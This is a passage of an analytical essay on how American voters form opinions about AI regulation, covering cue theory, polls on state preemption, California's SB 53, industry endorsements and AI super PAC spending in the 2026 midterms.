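Another defence of uninformed voters is that their mistakes may cancel out. The eighteenth-century theorist Condorcet showed how this could happen. Suppose 10,001 voters choose between two AI laws, and each independently has a 51% chance of picking the better one. The majority picks the better law about 98% of the time. But if one misleading advertisement lowers every voter's chance to 49%, the majority picks the better law about 2% of the time. Claims such as "China will win" reach millions of people in the same form, so any errors they cause are unlikely to cancel out.

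Bartels tested the idea in 1996 on the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He compared well-informed and poorly informed voters with similar characteristics to estimate how each person would have voted if fully informed. He found that a person's probability of voting for a given candidate differed from this estimate by about ten percentage points on average. These differences partly cancelled out when all the votes were added up, but presidents seeking re-election still did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democratic candidates almost two points better.

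The method assumes that a poorly informed voter who learned more would vote like a well-informed person of similar background. That may be wrong, because people who choose to follow politics can have different values from those who do not, even at the same age and income.

A rough version of Bartels's comparison is possible for AI. In the surveys by Lundgren and Tallberg and by the Future of Life Institute, people who knew more about AI were about as cautious as everyone else, or more so. Knowing little about AI therefore does not seem to make people more cautious, but unlike Bartels's analysis, neither comparison adjusted for other differences between the groups.

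Shortcuts can also make some voters' decisions worse. *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making* (Lau and Redlawsk, 2001) reports four experiments in which 657 American adults took part in an invented presidential campaign. Headings such as a candidate's "stand on defense spending" scrolled down a screen and disappeared, and participants clicked on those they wanted to read while they were visible. The researchers recorded how much each person relied on party, ideology, endorsements, polls and the candidates' appearance. They counted a vote as correct if it went to the candidate who best matched the participant's own views on the subjects the participant had looked into.

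Heavy use of shortcuts raised the probability of a correct vote by 20% among politically sophisticated participants but lowered it by almost 21% among unsophisticated ones. An endorsement saves effort, but a voter still has to know what the endorsing group wants. Lau and Redlawsk point out that endorsements mislead people when the group's reason for supporting a candidate differs from the one voters assume.

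Participants decided for themselves how much to rely on shortcuts, which weakens the comparison. Unsophisticated people who clicked mainly on photographs and polls may have been less interested in the task, which could also explain their poor choices. The participants were volunteers, and 47% had finished college. The result still matters for AI because it comes from the primary stage of the campaign, when all of a voter's candidates belonged to the same party and voters could not use party labels to choose between them. Voters face much the same difficulty on an issue where neither party has a settled position.

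Voters can also ignore policy and judge the government by results. Bartels doubts that they can do even this well. He and Christopher Achen found that after sharks killed four people off New Jersey in the summer of 1916, President Woodrow Wilson lost as much as 10% of his expected vote in the towns where the attacks happened. Other political scientists have since disputed the finding, but judging by results is still difficult for AI. A voter who punishes the president for a hacking incident has to know whether any rule the president rejected would have prevented it, and results can't guide voters on disasters that haven't happened yet.

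### What a cue needs

Lupia and the political scientist Mathew McCubbins later studied when it is reasonable to trust someone else's advice. In a press release from Newswise (1998), they say that a reasoned choice does not require full information but "the ability to predict the consequences of actions". Advice helps people make such predictions if the adviser knows the subject and the listener has reason to believe the adviser. Such reasons include shared interests, a penalty for misleading people, or a good chance that someone will check the advice.

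To use a shortcut reliably, a voter needs to know who is speaking, what the speaker wants and which side they are on, and the speaker must face some penalty for misleading people. The insurance industry met these conditions far better in 1988 than AI companies did in 2026.

| Condition | Insurance companies in 1988 | AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voters know the sender | Mostly, though the industry also paid groups that looked like consumer organisations | The largest companies are well known, but trade associations and campaign groups are not |
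| Voters know what the sender wants | Yes, higher profits from premiums | Only partly, since companies want sales, fewer lawsuits, weaker rivals and no serious accidents |
| The position is clear | Yes, for or against each numbered initiative | Often not, because a company can favour "regulation" and oppose a particular bill |
| Misleading people is costly | Somewhat, because opponents could expose it | Somewhat, but outsiders can rarely check a claim about an unreleased model |

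A company's support for a national AI law is especially hard for voters to interpret. The company may think AI is dangerous, or it may want a weak federal law that would override stricter state laws. In both cases, voters hear only that the company supports regulation.

Experts are a flawed cue for a different reason, which is that they disagree. They know the subject, and university scientists usually have less money at stake than companies do. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A campaigner on either side can therefore find a distinguished scientist to quote, and a voter who hears only one of them won't know how many disagree.

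Experts agreed more on what to do, and about 70% of the researchers thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority. Expert opinion on a particular measure may therefore be a more reliable cue than expert opinion on the size of the danger. Voters lose that advantage if campaigns mainly quote scientists on how frightening AI is.

### When an AI company supports a safety law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) shows how hard it is to interpret a company's endorsement. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees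 who warn about catastrophic risks. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

The industry was divided. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it (*Anthropic is endorsing SB 53*, 2025). Two technology industry groups, the Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August without taking a position on the bill. It asked that California treat companies as compliant if they followed the European Union's code of practice or had a safety agreement with a federal agency.

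A voter who knew only that Anthropic supported the bill could conclude, among other things, that it was a good rule. Anthropic argued that without a legal duty, competing companies would be tempted to cut back the safety reports they now publish voluntarily. A law that binds all large developers removes that temptation, so a company that worries about accidents has a reason to want it. Safety organisations with no models to sell, including Encode, also backed the bill.

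The endorsement could also mean that the rule was weak. Anthropic acknowledged that the bill would formalise practices that it and several competitors already followed, so it would have to change little to comply. Legislators had removed a requirement for outside audits shortly before the endorsement. A fine of $1 million is small for a company with billions in revenue.

Or Anthropic may have hoped to burden its competitors. A company that already publishes safety plans gains when rivals have to start doing so. This explanation is less convincing for SB 53, because the bill's revenue threshold exempts small companies from the main duties and large companies can easily afford them. The explanation would fit a costly licensing system much better.

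All three explanations can be partly true. SB 53 could be useful because it stops large companies from abandoning their current practices, weak because it requires little beyond them, and slightly worse for companies that had published less. A voter who knows only that Anthropic supports the bill can't tell how much each explanation matters.

An AI company's endorsement can make a careful voter think a bill is less likely to be useful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the voter first thinks the bill is equally likely to be useful, weak or mainly a burden on the company's rivals. The voter also thinks the company would endorse a useful bill 30% of the time, a weak one 80% of the time and one that burdens its rivals 70% of the time. After an endorsement, the chance that the bill is useful falls from 33% to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.8 + 0.7), or 17%.

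Now the voter learns that the trade associations oppose the bill. The chance that they would do so is 80% in the first case, 20% in the second and 90% in the third. Finally, the voter learns that a safety group with nothing to sell endorses it, for which the chances are 80%, 30% and 30%. If we treat the cues as independent and multiply the chances at each step, we get the following results.

| What the voter knows | Useful | Weak | Mainly a burden on rivals |
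|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| An AI company endorses the bill | 17% | 44% | 39% |
| Trade associations also oppose it | 23% | 16% | 61% |
| An independent safety group also endorses it | 45% | 11% | 44% |

Opposition from the rest of the industry makes it much less likely that the bill is weak, but it doesn't help the voter tell a useful bill from one that hurts competitors. The independent group's position helps more with that. Even after hearing three cues and doing the arithmetic correctly, this voter would give the bill no better than even odds of being useful. Most real voters would have heard at most one of these cues.

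Voters can go badly wrong with simpler rules. Alvanetta Alexander, the nurse in Georgia who thought that companies regulate "toward their own interest", had a sensible reason to reject self-regulation. But someone who extended her reasoning into a rule of opposing whatever companies support would have had reason both to oppose SB 53, because Anthropic supported it, and to support it, because the trade associations did not. The AI industry sends voters conflicting signals, whereas the insurance industry in 1988 sent one that nearly everyone could interpret.

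### Do party cues work on AI?

The easiest cue for most American voters is their party's position. *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), by the political scientist John Zaller, gives the standard account. People have to receive a message before it can affect them, and those who follow politics receive more messages. They tend to accept messages from their own side and resist those from the other. When a pollster asks a question, people answer from whichever accepted messages come to mind. Attentive voters in both parties should therefore move in the same direction when their leaders agree, and divide more sharply than other voters when their leaders disagree.

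Political scientists have found that voters often take their opinions from a candidate they already support. In the 2000 presidential election, a proposal to privatise part of Social Security, the public pension system, took up more than a tenth of television campaign news. By election day, voters' views on it closely matched their choice of candidate. But Bartels recounts that Gabriel Lenz found little sign that the issue had changed votes. Most of the match came from people who learned where their preferred candidate stood and adopted that position.

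If the same thing happens with AI, opinions on it could become strongly linked to votes even though the issue hasn't changed anyone's vote. A leader's position would also be a poor cue by Lupia's standard, because voters would copy it without using it to work out whether a rule served their interests.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in February and March 2026 that views on AI regulation were less partisan than views on other subjects, but the size of the party gap depended greatly on what the question was about.

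| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
| Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Donald Trump | 73% | 8% | 65 points |

The 65-point gap on AI was the smallest among the eight policy areas Annenberg asked about, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. On AI, 24% of all respondents thought Harris would have done about the same as Trump, the highest share for any area. Annenberg suggests that AI may be too new to have established party lines.

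A gap of 65 points is still very large for an issue without party lines. Many respondents probably had no idea what Harris would have done about AI and answered according to which politician they liked. The two questions cover different things, so the extra 41 points do not measure the effect of naming the candidates. But the larger gap suggests that partisans are ready to use a leader's name as a cue on AI even when they know little about that leader's plans.

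Party leaders had given voters little guidance on AI. Battiston and colleagues used keyword lists to sort American, German and Italian leaders' Facebook posts from 2020 to November 2025, and the main parties' most recent national election programmes, by main topic. AI and automation were not prominent in either. This method may have missed some statements, since a post about competition with China that mentioned AI once would probably be classed as foreign policy. The posts also come only from Facebook and predate the arguments of 2026.

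In the control group, 64% of voters said politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and 45% were willing to sign one of three online petitions on these issues. Battiston and colleagues suggest that parties stay quiet because nobody yet knows who will gain or lose from the technology. Populist parties in particular benefit little from an issue on which most people hold moderate views.

The researchers tested what would happen if politicians spoke up by having three randomly chosen groups each read a different statement by an invented politician. The table compares these groups with the control group, which read no statement.

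| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| AI and automation will create jobs, so government should promote them | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| The effects are uncertain, so government should promote them and protect workers | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| AI and automation will destroy jobs, so government should protect workers | +6.7 points | No clear change |

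People moved towards the view they had read, whatever their political ideology. The paper's title says that "politicizing AI" reduces mobilisation, but this was true of only two of the three statements. The signing results also measure intention, and only about 3% of the whole sample went on to sign a petition on the website.

The experiment also did not test party cues. The invented politician had no party, so respondents could judge only the argument and, unlike voters in a campaign, could not tell whose side the speaker was on. The statements were also about jobs and did not mention tests, audits or catastrophic risk.

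Surveys of politicians give some idea of which policies party cues would favor. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. Democratic and Republican officials expected similar effects from AI, but Democrats were more supportive of most policies to address them. That suggests the division came more from general beliefs about government than from views specific to AI.

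The partisan gap also narrowed after ChatGPT appeared. In 2022, 75% of Democratic officials and 43% of Republican officials thought that AI should be regulated. A year later the figures were 84% and 68%, which halved the gap from 32 points to 16. However, 52% of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt adequately informed, so voters who adopted an official's position would often be relying on a guess.

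No published experiment seems to have attributed positions on frontier AI rules to real party leaders. The Institute for Family Studies survey by Toscano and Stone came close, but it showed respondents quotations without the speakers' names. A second group could have read the same quotations with the names attached. If Republicans agreed more with David Sacks's call to cut red tape once they knew that he had been Trump's adviser, and Democrats agreed less, the difference between the groups would measure the effect of the cue. The researchers could also ask everyone how closely they follow politics, since Zaller's account predicts the largest differences among people who already know which side Sacks is on.

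### The signals of September 2026

Voters received more cues about AI from well-known people in September 2026 than in the years Battiston and colleagues studied. On 9 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for the others.

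According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that "Dario is right". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat.

President Trump took the opposite side from Amodei. By 14 September he had rejected AI guardrails and said the only one needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. Later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. That day he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee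 to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

Amodei's appeal meets some of the conditions for a good cue. Many people knew about it, judging by the Reuters/Ipsos poll that month. His position was clear, and outsiders can check whether Anthropic gives the evaluators access. His interests are harder to judge, because a slowdown would reduce the risk of an accident but could also protect the leading companies from newcomers.

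Support from his rivals Altman and Musk makes it less likely that Amodei simply wanted to hold them back. But a slowdown could still benefit all three, because companies that agree to develop products more slowly can spend less on competing with one another. Competition authorities usually distrust such agreements for this reason. A voter would learn more from the support of someone who stood to lose from a slowdown, such as a chip manufacturer.

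Voters can learn even less from the accord about the companies that signed it. A company that sincerely wants outside checks has a reason to sign, and so does one that hopes a voluntary promise will head off a law. If both would certainly sign, a voter who thought there was a 40% chance that a company was sincere should still think so after it signs. Meta and Anthropic both signed within weeks of disagreeing about whether the industry needed to slow down.

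Trump's position is the clearest party cue of the month, but it concerns the pace of AI more than the rules for it. He refused to slow development, yet he signed a document that calls for external auditors. A Republican who follows him could reject a pause and still favour audits, at least voluntary ones. A Democrat who takes Trump's opposition as a reason to support regulation still can't tell from it whether to prefer a licensing system or a duty to report incidents.

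It is not clear how many Republicans followed him. A majority of Republicans still told AP-NORC at the end of the month that AI was developing too fast. The parties were further apart than in YouGov's May poll. Zaller would predict this once leaders take sides, but differences between the two polls could also explain it. To find out whether Trump changed minds, researchers would have to re-interview people who had answered the same questions before September, as Lenz did with voters in 2000.

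The accord could still give voters a useful cue later. Every signatory has promised an external auditor, and a company with serious problems has more to lose from publishing the auditor's full report. Voters who can't assess a frontier model could check which companies publish it.

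## How firm is support once voters hear both sides?

The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that many people's answers to policy questions change almost at random from one interview to the next. If opinions on AI are like that, a good opposing argument could undo the large majorities for regulation. The evidence suggests that support for AI rules in general is firmer, but opinion on whether states or Congress should write them depends heavily on the question asked.

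### Answers without opinions

Converse used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 65% took the same side in successive interviews, and 50% would have done so if everyone had answered at random. If some people have a settled view and always repeat it, while everyone else picks a side at random, then about 30% have a settled view. Half of the other 70% repeat their earlier side by chance, which brings the total to 65%.

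Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions can produce the same pattern, since someone with a stable but moderate view may answer an unclear question either way. But some people clearly do answer without having an opinion. When George Bishop and colleagues asked about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, about a third of respondents gave a view on it.

Interviewing the same people again would best test how firm support for AI regulation is, but no survey seems to have published how many individuals changed their answers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the same core questions of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, and its tables compare the totals for the two rounds.

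Overall support can stay stable while support within each party changes. In surveys by the Program for Public Consultation, 81% of respondents in 2024 and 79% in 2025 wanted AI programs that make important decisions to pass a test before use (*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). But Republican support rose from 76% to 84%, while Democratic support fell from 88% to 81%.

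Even so, random answers are unlikely to explain a majority this large, because people who answer at random should split about evenly. If 79% favour a rule and 21% do not, at most 42% of the sample answered at random, half on each side. That leaves at least 58% with settled support. This estimate would be too high if people without an opinion tend to say yes, as they often do on agree/disagree questions.

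Voters seem surer of what they want from AI policy than of what politicians are doing about it. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September that names no sponsor, found that 29% were not sure whether they approved of President Trump's handling of AI policy, while only 2% were unsure about his overall performance. Asked whether they put safety or innovation first, 76% chose safety and 11% were not sure.

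Wording still matters a lot. Before the 2024 election, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,053 people in an online survey whether AI progress should go faster or slower, with no other answer offered. 83% chose slower and 17% chose faster. In the same survey, only 50% agreed that it would be good if progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", while 33% disagreed and 17% were not sure. Part of the gap is because the second question proposed a stronger step, but some of the 83% probably had no firm view on AI's speed.

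### One-sided messages

In a May 2024 experiment, published the next year in *Science Communication*, researchers tested how far a single message moves opinion. They randomly assigned American adults to read one of two mock news articles of about 400 words, or only a short definition of AI. One article said AI would bring better diagnoses, safer streets and personalised lessons. The other covered the same subjects but warned of errors, surveillance and students who never learn to write.

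The table shows how much each article changed average answers on 7-point scales, compared with the definition alone.

| What people rated | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No significant change | +0.21 |

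The article on risks changed people's beliefs about AI much more than their views on regulation. The article on benefits made people more optimistic but did not make them think regulation less important.

These estimates are less certain because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a rule that could not apply to the control group. This left 829 and 877 people in the two article groups and 1,330 in the control group. If the remaining readers were more attentive or more interested in AI, that could explain part of the difference between them and the control group.

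Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found a similar pattern among 2,142 Americans. One group read that AI could cut energy use in buildings, another read that its electricity demand could rival that of whole countries, and a third read nothing. Participants then rated several statements from −100 to +100, including one on whether AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation.

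The negative message raised support for regulation by 5.4 points, from an average of about 42. The positive message lowered it by 4.2 points, but the fall was not statistically significant. If the message had no effect, chance alone would produce a fall at least that large about 7% of the time. The paper's abstract nonetheless lists lower support for regulation among the effects of positive messages.

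Beliefs about AI's effect on the environment moved far more, by 21 points upwards and 29 points downwards. Support for regulation changed by only about a fifth as much as the belief each message targeted. Participants who had read any message also rated themselves about 4 to 5 points less informed than the control group did, perhaps because they had not thought about AI's energy use before.

In both experiments, good news about AI did little to weaken demand for rules. Opponents may do better by attacking the rules themselves. The race argument, for example, seemed to reduce support for limits in the 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project.

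### When opposed arguments meet

In a campaign, voters usually hear more than one side. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) argued that experiments that present only one side therefore exaggerate how easily opinion moves. In one of their examples, 85% of respondents would allow a hate group to hold a rally when the question mentioned the importance of free speech, but only 45% would when it mentioned the risk of violence. When people heard both considerations, they tended to choose the side that fit their values.

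This suggests that hearing both sides of the AI debate would not push every voter towards the middle. A voter who cares most about safety might reject a licensing law after hearing only the warning that China will win, then support it after also hearing about accidents. A voter who cares most about national power might move the other way, and the two could end up further apart.

Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) tested whether the quality of an argument matters more than repetition. They asked one group of people to rate arguments about a plan to limit urban growth, then gave different combinations of those arguments to other people. Protecting open space was a strong argument for the plan. Higher housing costs were a strong argument against it, and the claim that the issue was too complicated for voters to decide was a weak one.

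Strong arguments on opposite sides roughly cancelled each other out. A weak argument did not beat a strong one even when people read the weak one more often, and sometimes it backfired by making the strong argument more persuasive. If this holds for AI, a group that runs a weak advertisement many times could lose to an opponent with one strong argument.

The theory cannot predict which AI arguments will be strong, because researchers measure strength by asking people what they find convincing. Chong and Druckman later found that when people received opposing messages weeks apart, the most recent one often had the larger effect, which gives an advantage to whoever advertises last before an election.

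Adding facts to an argument may not make it much more persuasive. Druckman and Toby Bolsen (2011) studied opinion on genetically modified food and carbon nanotubes, tiny carbon structures that most people had never heard of. Arguments that cited scientific evidence were no more persuasive than similar arguments that did not. Once people had formed an opinion, they also tended to read new, mixed evidence as supporting it. The first side to explain frontier AI rules to a voter could therefore have a lasting advantage.

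The Program for Public Consultation's surveys come closest to testing support for AI rules against opposing arguments. Experts from both sides of the debate reviewed the briefings and arguments. In 2025, 59% to 69% of respondents found each argument against regulating decision-making AI convincing, and 77% to 84% found each argument in favour convincing. After reading both sets, 78% supported government audits of programs already in use, and nearly the same share supported tests before use.

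The arguments for these rules were stronger by Chong and Druckman's measure. But the briefing may have helped them, because in 2024 respondents read a list of harms AI had caused and a comparison with drug testing before they saw any arguments. The published figures also include only people's final recommendations, so we can't tell how many changed their minds.

Hearing both sides can leave more people undecided without changing which side leads. In the AI Policy Institute's survey of 1,053 people, 9% to 17% were not sure about simple agree/disagree statements. When questions included arguments for and against a policy, 23% to 30% answered "don't know". Those questions also covered more technical subjects, such as Chinese companies' access to American cloud computing. Respondents still favoured restricting that access by 61% to 10%.

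### The dispute over state laws

Poll sponsors on opposing sides have polled most on whether Congress should preempt state AI laws. The House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May 2025, and the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it on 1 July, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*, an opinion article sceptical of preemption, says supporters then tried and failed to add preemption to a defence bill. President Trump issued an executive order on the subject in December.

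TechNet, a technology trade association, wants a single national policy. Morning Consult surveyed 2,065 registered voters online for TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) and another 1,978 for TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025). The Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption, worked with YouGov on two surveys. *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) covers the first, of 763 people who voted in 2024. *Poll* covers the second, from November 2025, but doesn't give a sample size.

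| Sponsor | Date | What voters judged | National policy, or blocking states | State laws, or against blocking them | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | 3–4 June 2025 | "A single national development policy" or "50 individual states mandating their own" | 71% | 29% | Not offered |
| Institute for Family Studies | 18 June 2025 | A law to "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years" | 18% | 55% | 27% |
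| TechNet | 22–24 November 2025 | Same as in June | 71% | 29% | Not offered |
| Institute for Family Studies | November 2025 | A provision in a military spending bill to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence" | 19% | 57% | 24% |

The sponsors' results contradict each other because they asked different questions. Each sponsor got almost the same answer twice, so chance and changing opinion don't explain the contradiction. The choice TechNet offered assumes that a national policy will exist, while the Institute for Family Studies described a ban on state rules without mentioning any federal rules to replace them. A voter can sensibly prefer one national law and still object to blocking state rules before Congress has passed it. If the June samples represent the same public, at least 26% of voters held both views (71 + 55 − 100).

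TechNet's question also didn't offer a "don't know" option. About a quarter of voters told the Institute for Family Studies that they were not sure, and when TechNet did offer "don't know" on questions about state and national rules, 14% to 23% chose it.

In June, TechNet repeated its main question after asking nine questions about state laws, only one of which mentioned an argument for letting states lead. Support for a national policy rose from 71% to 76%. The title of TechNet's *New Poll* uses the second figure. In November, each respondent answered twelve questions before the main question was repeated, and support rose from 71% to 75%. Before rounding, the increase was about 4 points both times, so a longer list of arguments did not persuade more people. Some respondents may have repeated their first answer to stay consistent.

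Some of TechNet's arguments were also misleading. It told voters that states had considered more than 1,000 AI bills that year. Commonplace counted 1,136 bills proposed in 2025. Of these, 136 became law, and only 26 of those laws regulated private companies' use or development of AI. In November, TechNet reported that 68% thought state and local authorities "should not set security standards" for AI. The question's actual wording was "national security standards", which many people would leave to the federal government whether or not they concerned AI.

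Opponents of preemption have used loaded wording too. In a May 2025 poll of 1,022 voters for Common Sense Media, 59% opposed the ten-year ban when asked directly, while 81% agreed with a statement that AI is exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". In November, the Institute for Family Studies claimed that majorities "across parties" rejected preemption, but only 43% of Trump voters did, with 25% in support and 32% not sure.

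The progressive group Demand Progress (2025), which had organised a coalition against preemption, surveyed 2,257 likely voters on 24–25 November, as TechNet was finishing its second poll. It reported that 70% of Democrats wanted their party's leaders in Congress to oppose a bill preempting state AI laws, while 15% wanted them to support one.

Two polls suggest that many voters care more about having some protection than about which level of government provides it, a view that neither side's main question let them express. In the Common Sense Media poll, 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, half chose to let states regulate until Congress passes a law.

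The 2025 polls may be a poor guide to opinion on later proposals. A bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would combine federal rules with preemption of state rules. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which opposes the bill, says it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Voters who rejected a ban on state rules that came with no federal rules might accept this exchange if the federal rules are strict enough.

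### Opinion after briefing and discussion

A deliberative poll measures what people think after they have had time to study a question. Organisers survey a group, give everyone balanced briefing materials, have them discuss proposals in small groups and question experts, then survey them again. James Fishkin of Stanford University developed the method in the 1980s, and organisers have used it more than 150 times in 50 countries, according to the Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*

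The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberation in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's AI act. The study compared them with a national control group of 273 people and a Colorado control group of 67, who did not take part. The margin of error on a difference between the two national groups is about 9 points, so the study can detect large changes of opinion but would miss many small ones.

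The deliberation also offers limited evidence about frontier AI, because participants discussed algorithms that make decisions about jobs, health care and housing. The act does not focus on generative systems such as chatbots. Colorado has since passed a successor to the act, after business groups and several state leaders criticised the original, according to Colorado Politics' *Survey* (2026).

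Learning more about AI does not necessarily make people more fearful of it. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues ran a deliberative poll, with a control group, on using AI in decision processes. Participants became more supportive of using AI after learning about specific applications. This does not show that they wanted fewer rules, since people may accept an AI system more readily because someone has tested it.

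In discussion, well-justified arguments also seem to matter more than novel ones. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that when participants in a deliberation expressed support for a proposal, their group's opinion tended to move towards it. The link was stronger when speakers justified their views well, but not when their arguments were novel. This fits Chong and Druckman's finding that a strong argument can have more influence than one repeated more often. However, expressions of support may also reflect a shift in opinion that was already under way.

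AI companies have helped convene other deliberations. Meta worked with Stanford on a multinational poll about chatbots, described in Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*. A later forum on AI agents involved Meta, Microsoft, Cohere and three other companies, according to Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI*. These events concerned how the products should work rather than what the law should require. A participant could want an agent to ask permission before spending money without wanting a law that requires this.

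## Did AI messages change votes in the 2026 US elections?

Messages about AI may have changed some votes, but nobody has measured how many. Democrats won across the country in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, when voters chose a new Congress and many state governors. Most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and over half told exit pollsters that data centres were a major factor in their vote. But the best-funded groups trying to influence AI policy mostly ran advertisements that did not mention AI, and the swing to the Democrats had other powerful causes.

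### Two rival networks

Most of the money came from two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light federal rules that override state laws. A few months later, two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First, which wants stricter rules. (The research company Public First, which polled Americans in 2024, is a separate organization.) Each network has one arm for Democratic candidates and one for Republicans.

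By June 2026, Leading the Future had $25 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, and $100 million tied to a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, personally gave $1 million to the Public First network. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that none of it was spent on elections. Half of the $80 million that the nonprofit raised came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift for public education can free other donations for campaigning. The nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't easily check whether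 this happens.

Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. The writer Molly White's tracker shows a much lower total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The gap probably arises because the larger figures include spending outside congressional races, such as the more than $2 million Leading the Future spent on the race for governor of Florida.

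Both networks spent most heavily in the primaries, where parties choose their candidates. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October.

### Why the win rates cannot be compared

In early November, NDTV Profit reported that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Two of Leading the Future's races were still too close to call. One was the Mississippi Senate race, where it supported the Republican Cindy Hyde-Smith. Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* later listed Mississippi among the states where Democrats won Senate seats, so she lost. Leading the Future's final total is therefore 41 or 42, depending on the other race.

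These figures give win rates of at least 85% for Leading the Future and 59% for Public First, but the rates mainly reflect which races each network entered. Leading the Future supported many candidates who were likely to win anyway. For example, Julia Letlow was already the favourite for both the Republican nomination and the Louisiana Senate seat when it backed her, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*.

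An invented example shows how much this can distort the results. Suppose candidates in safe seats win 98% of the time, candidates in close races win half the time, and money makes no difference. A network that backs 36 safe candidates and 12 in close races would expect about 41 winners out of 48. A network that backs 4 safe candidates and 13 in close races would expect about 10 out of 17. Both networks could have got their actual results even if their spending changed no votes.

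The candidates' parties also matter. Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally cited by Stan. It would be fairer to compare candidates of the same party in equally competitive seats. White's *Election results* does separate competitive races from safe ones, but it combines AI money with the cryptocurrency industry's.

A network can also win a race without gaining a supporter for its policy. Byron Donalds, the Republican whom Leading the Future helped in Florida, backed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among those it helped most, wants federal guardrails. The spending may still have been worthwhile if it gave the network access to lawmakers or discouraged others from supporting strict rules. White told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that a major aim of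 these super PACs was to send a message to other candidates. If so, election results can't fully measure their success, because it depends partly on how politicians behave.

### How much did they spend in South Carolina?

Leading the Future spent more to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, than any other candidate in a competitive general election race. News reports give different amounts. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, attributes $4.8 million to a new group closely linked to Leading the Future. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites a WIRED report of just over $2 million from American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm.

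| Amount | Source | Who spent it |
|---|---|---|
| $4.8 million | Stan | Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future |
| $4.8 million | Miller and colleagues | Building the Future, through two campaign arms |
| More than $4.1 million | NDTV Profit | The Leading the Future network |
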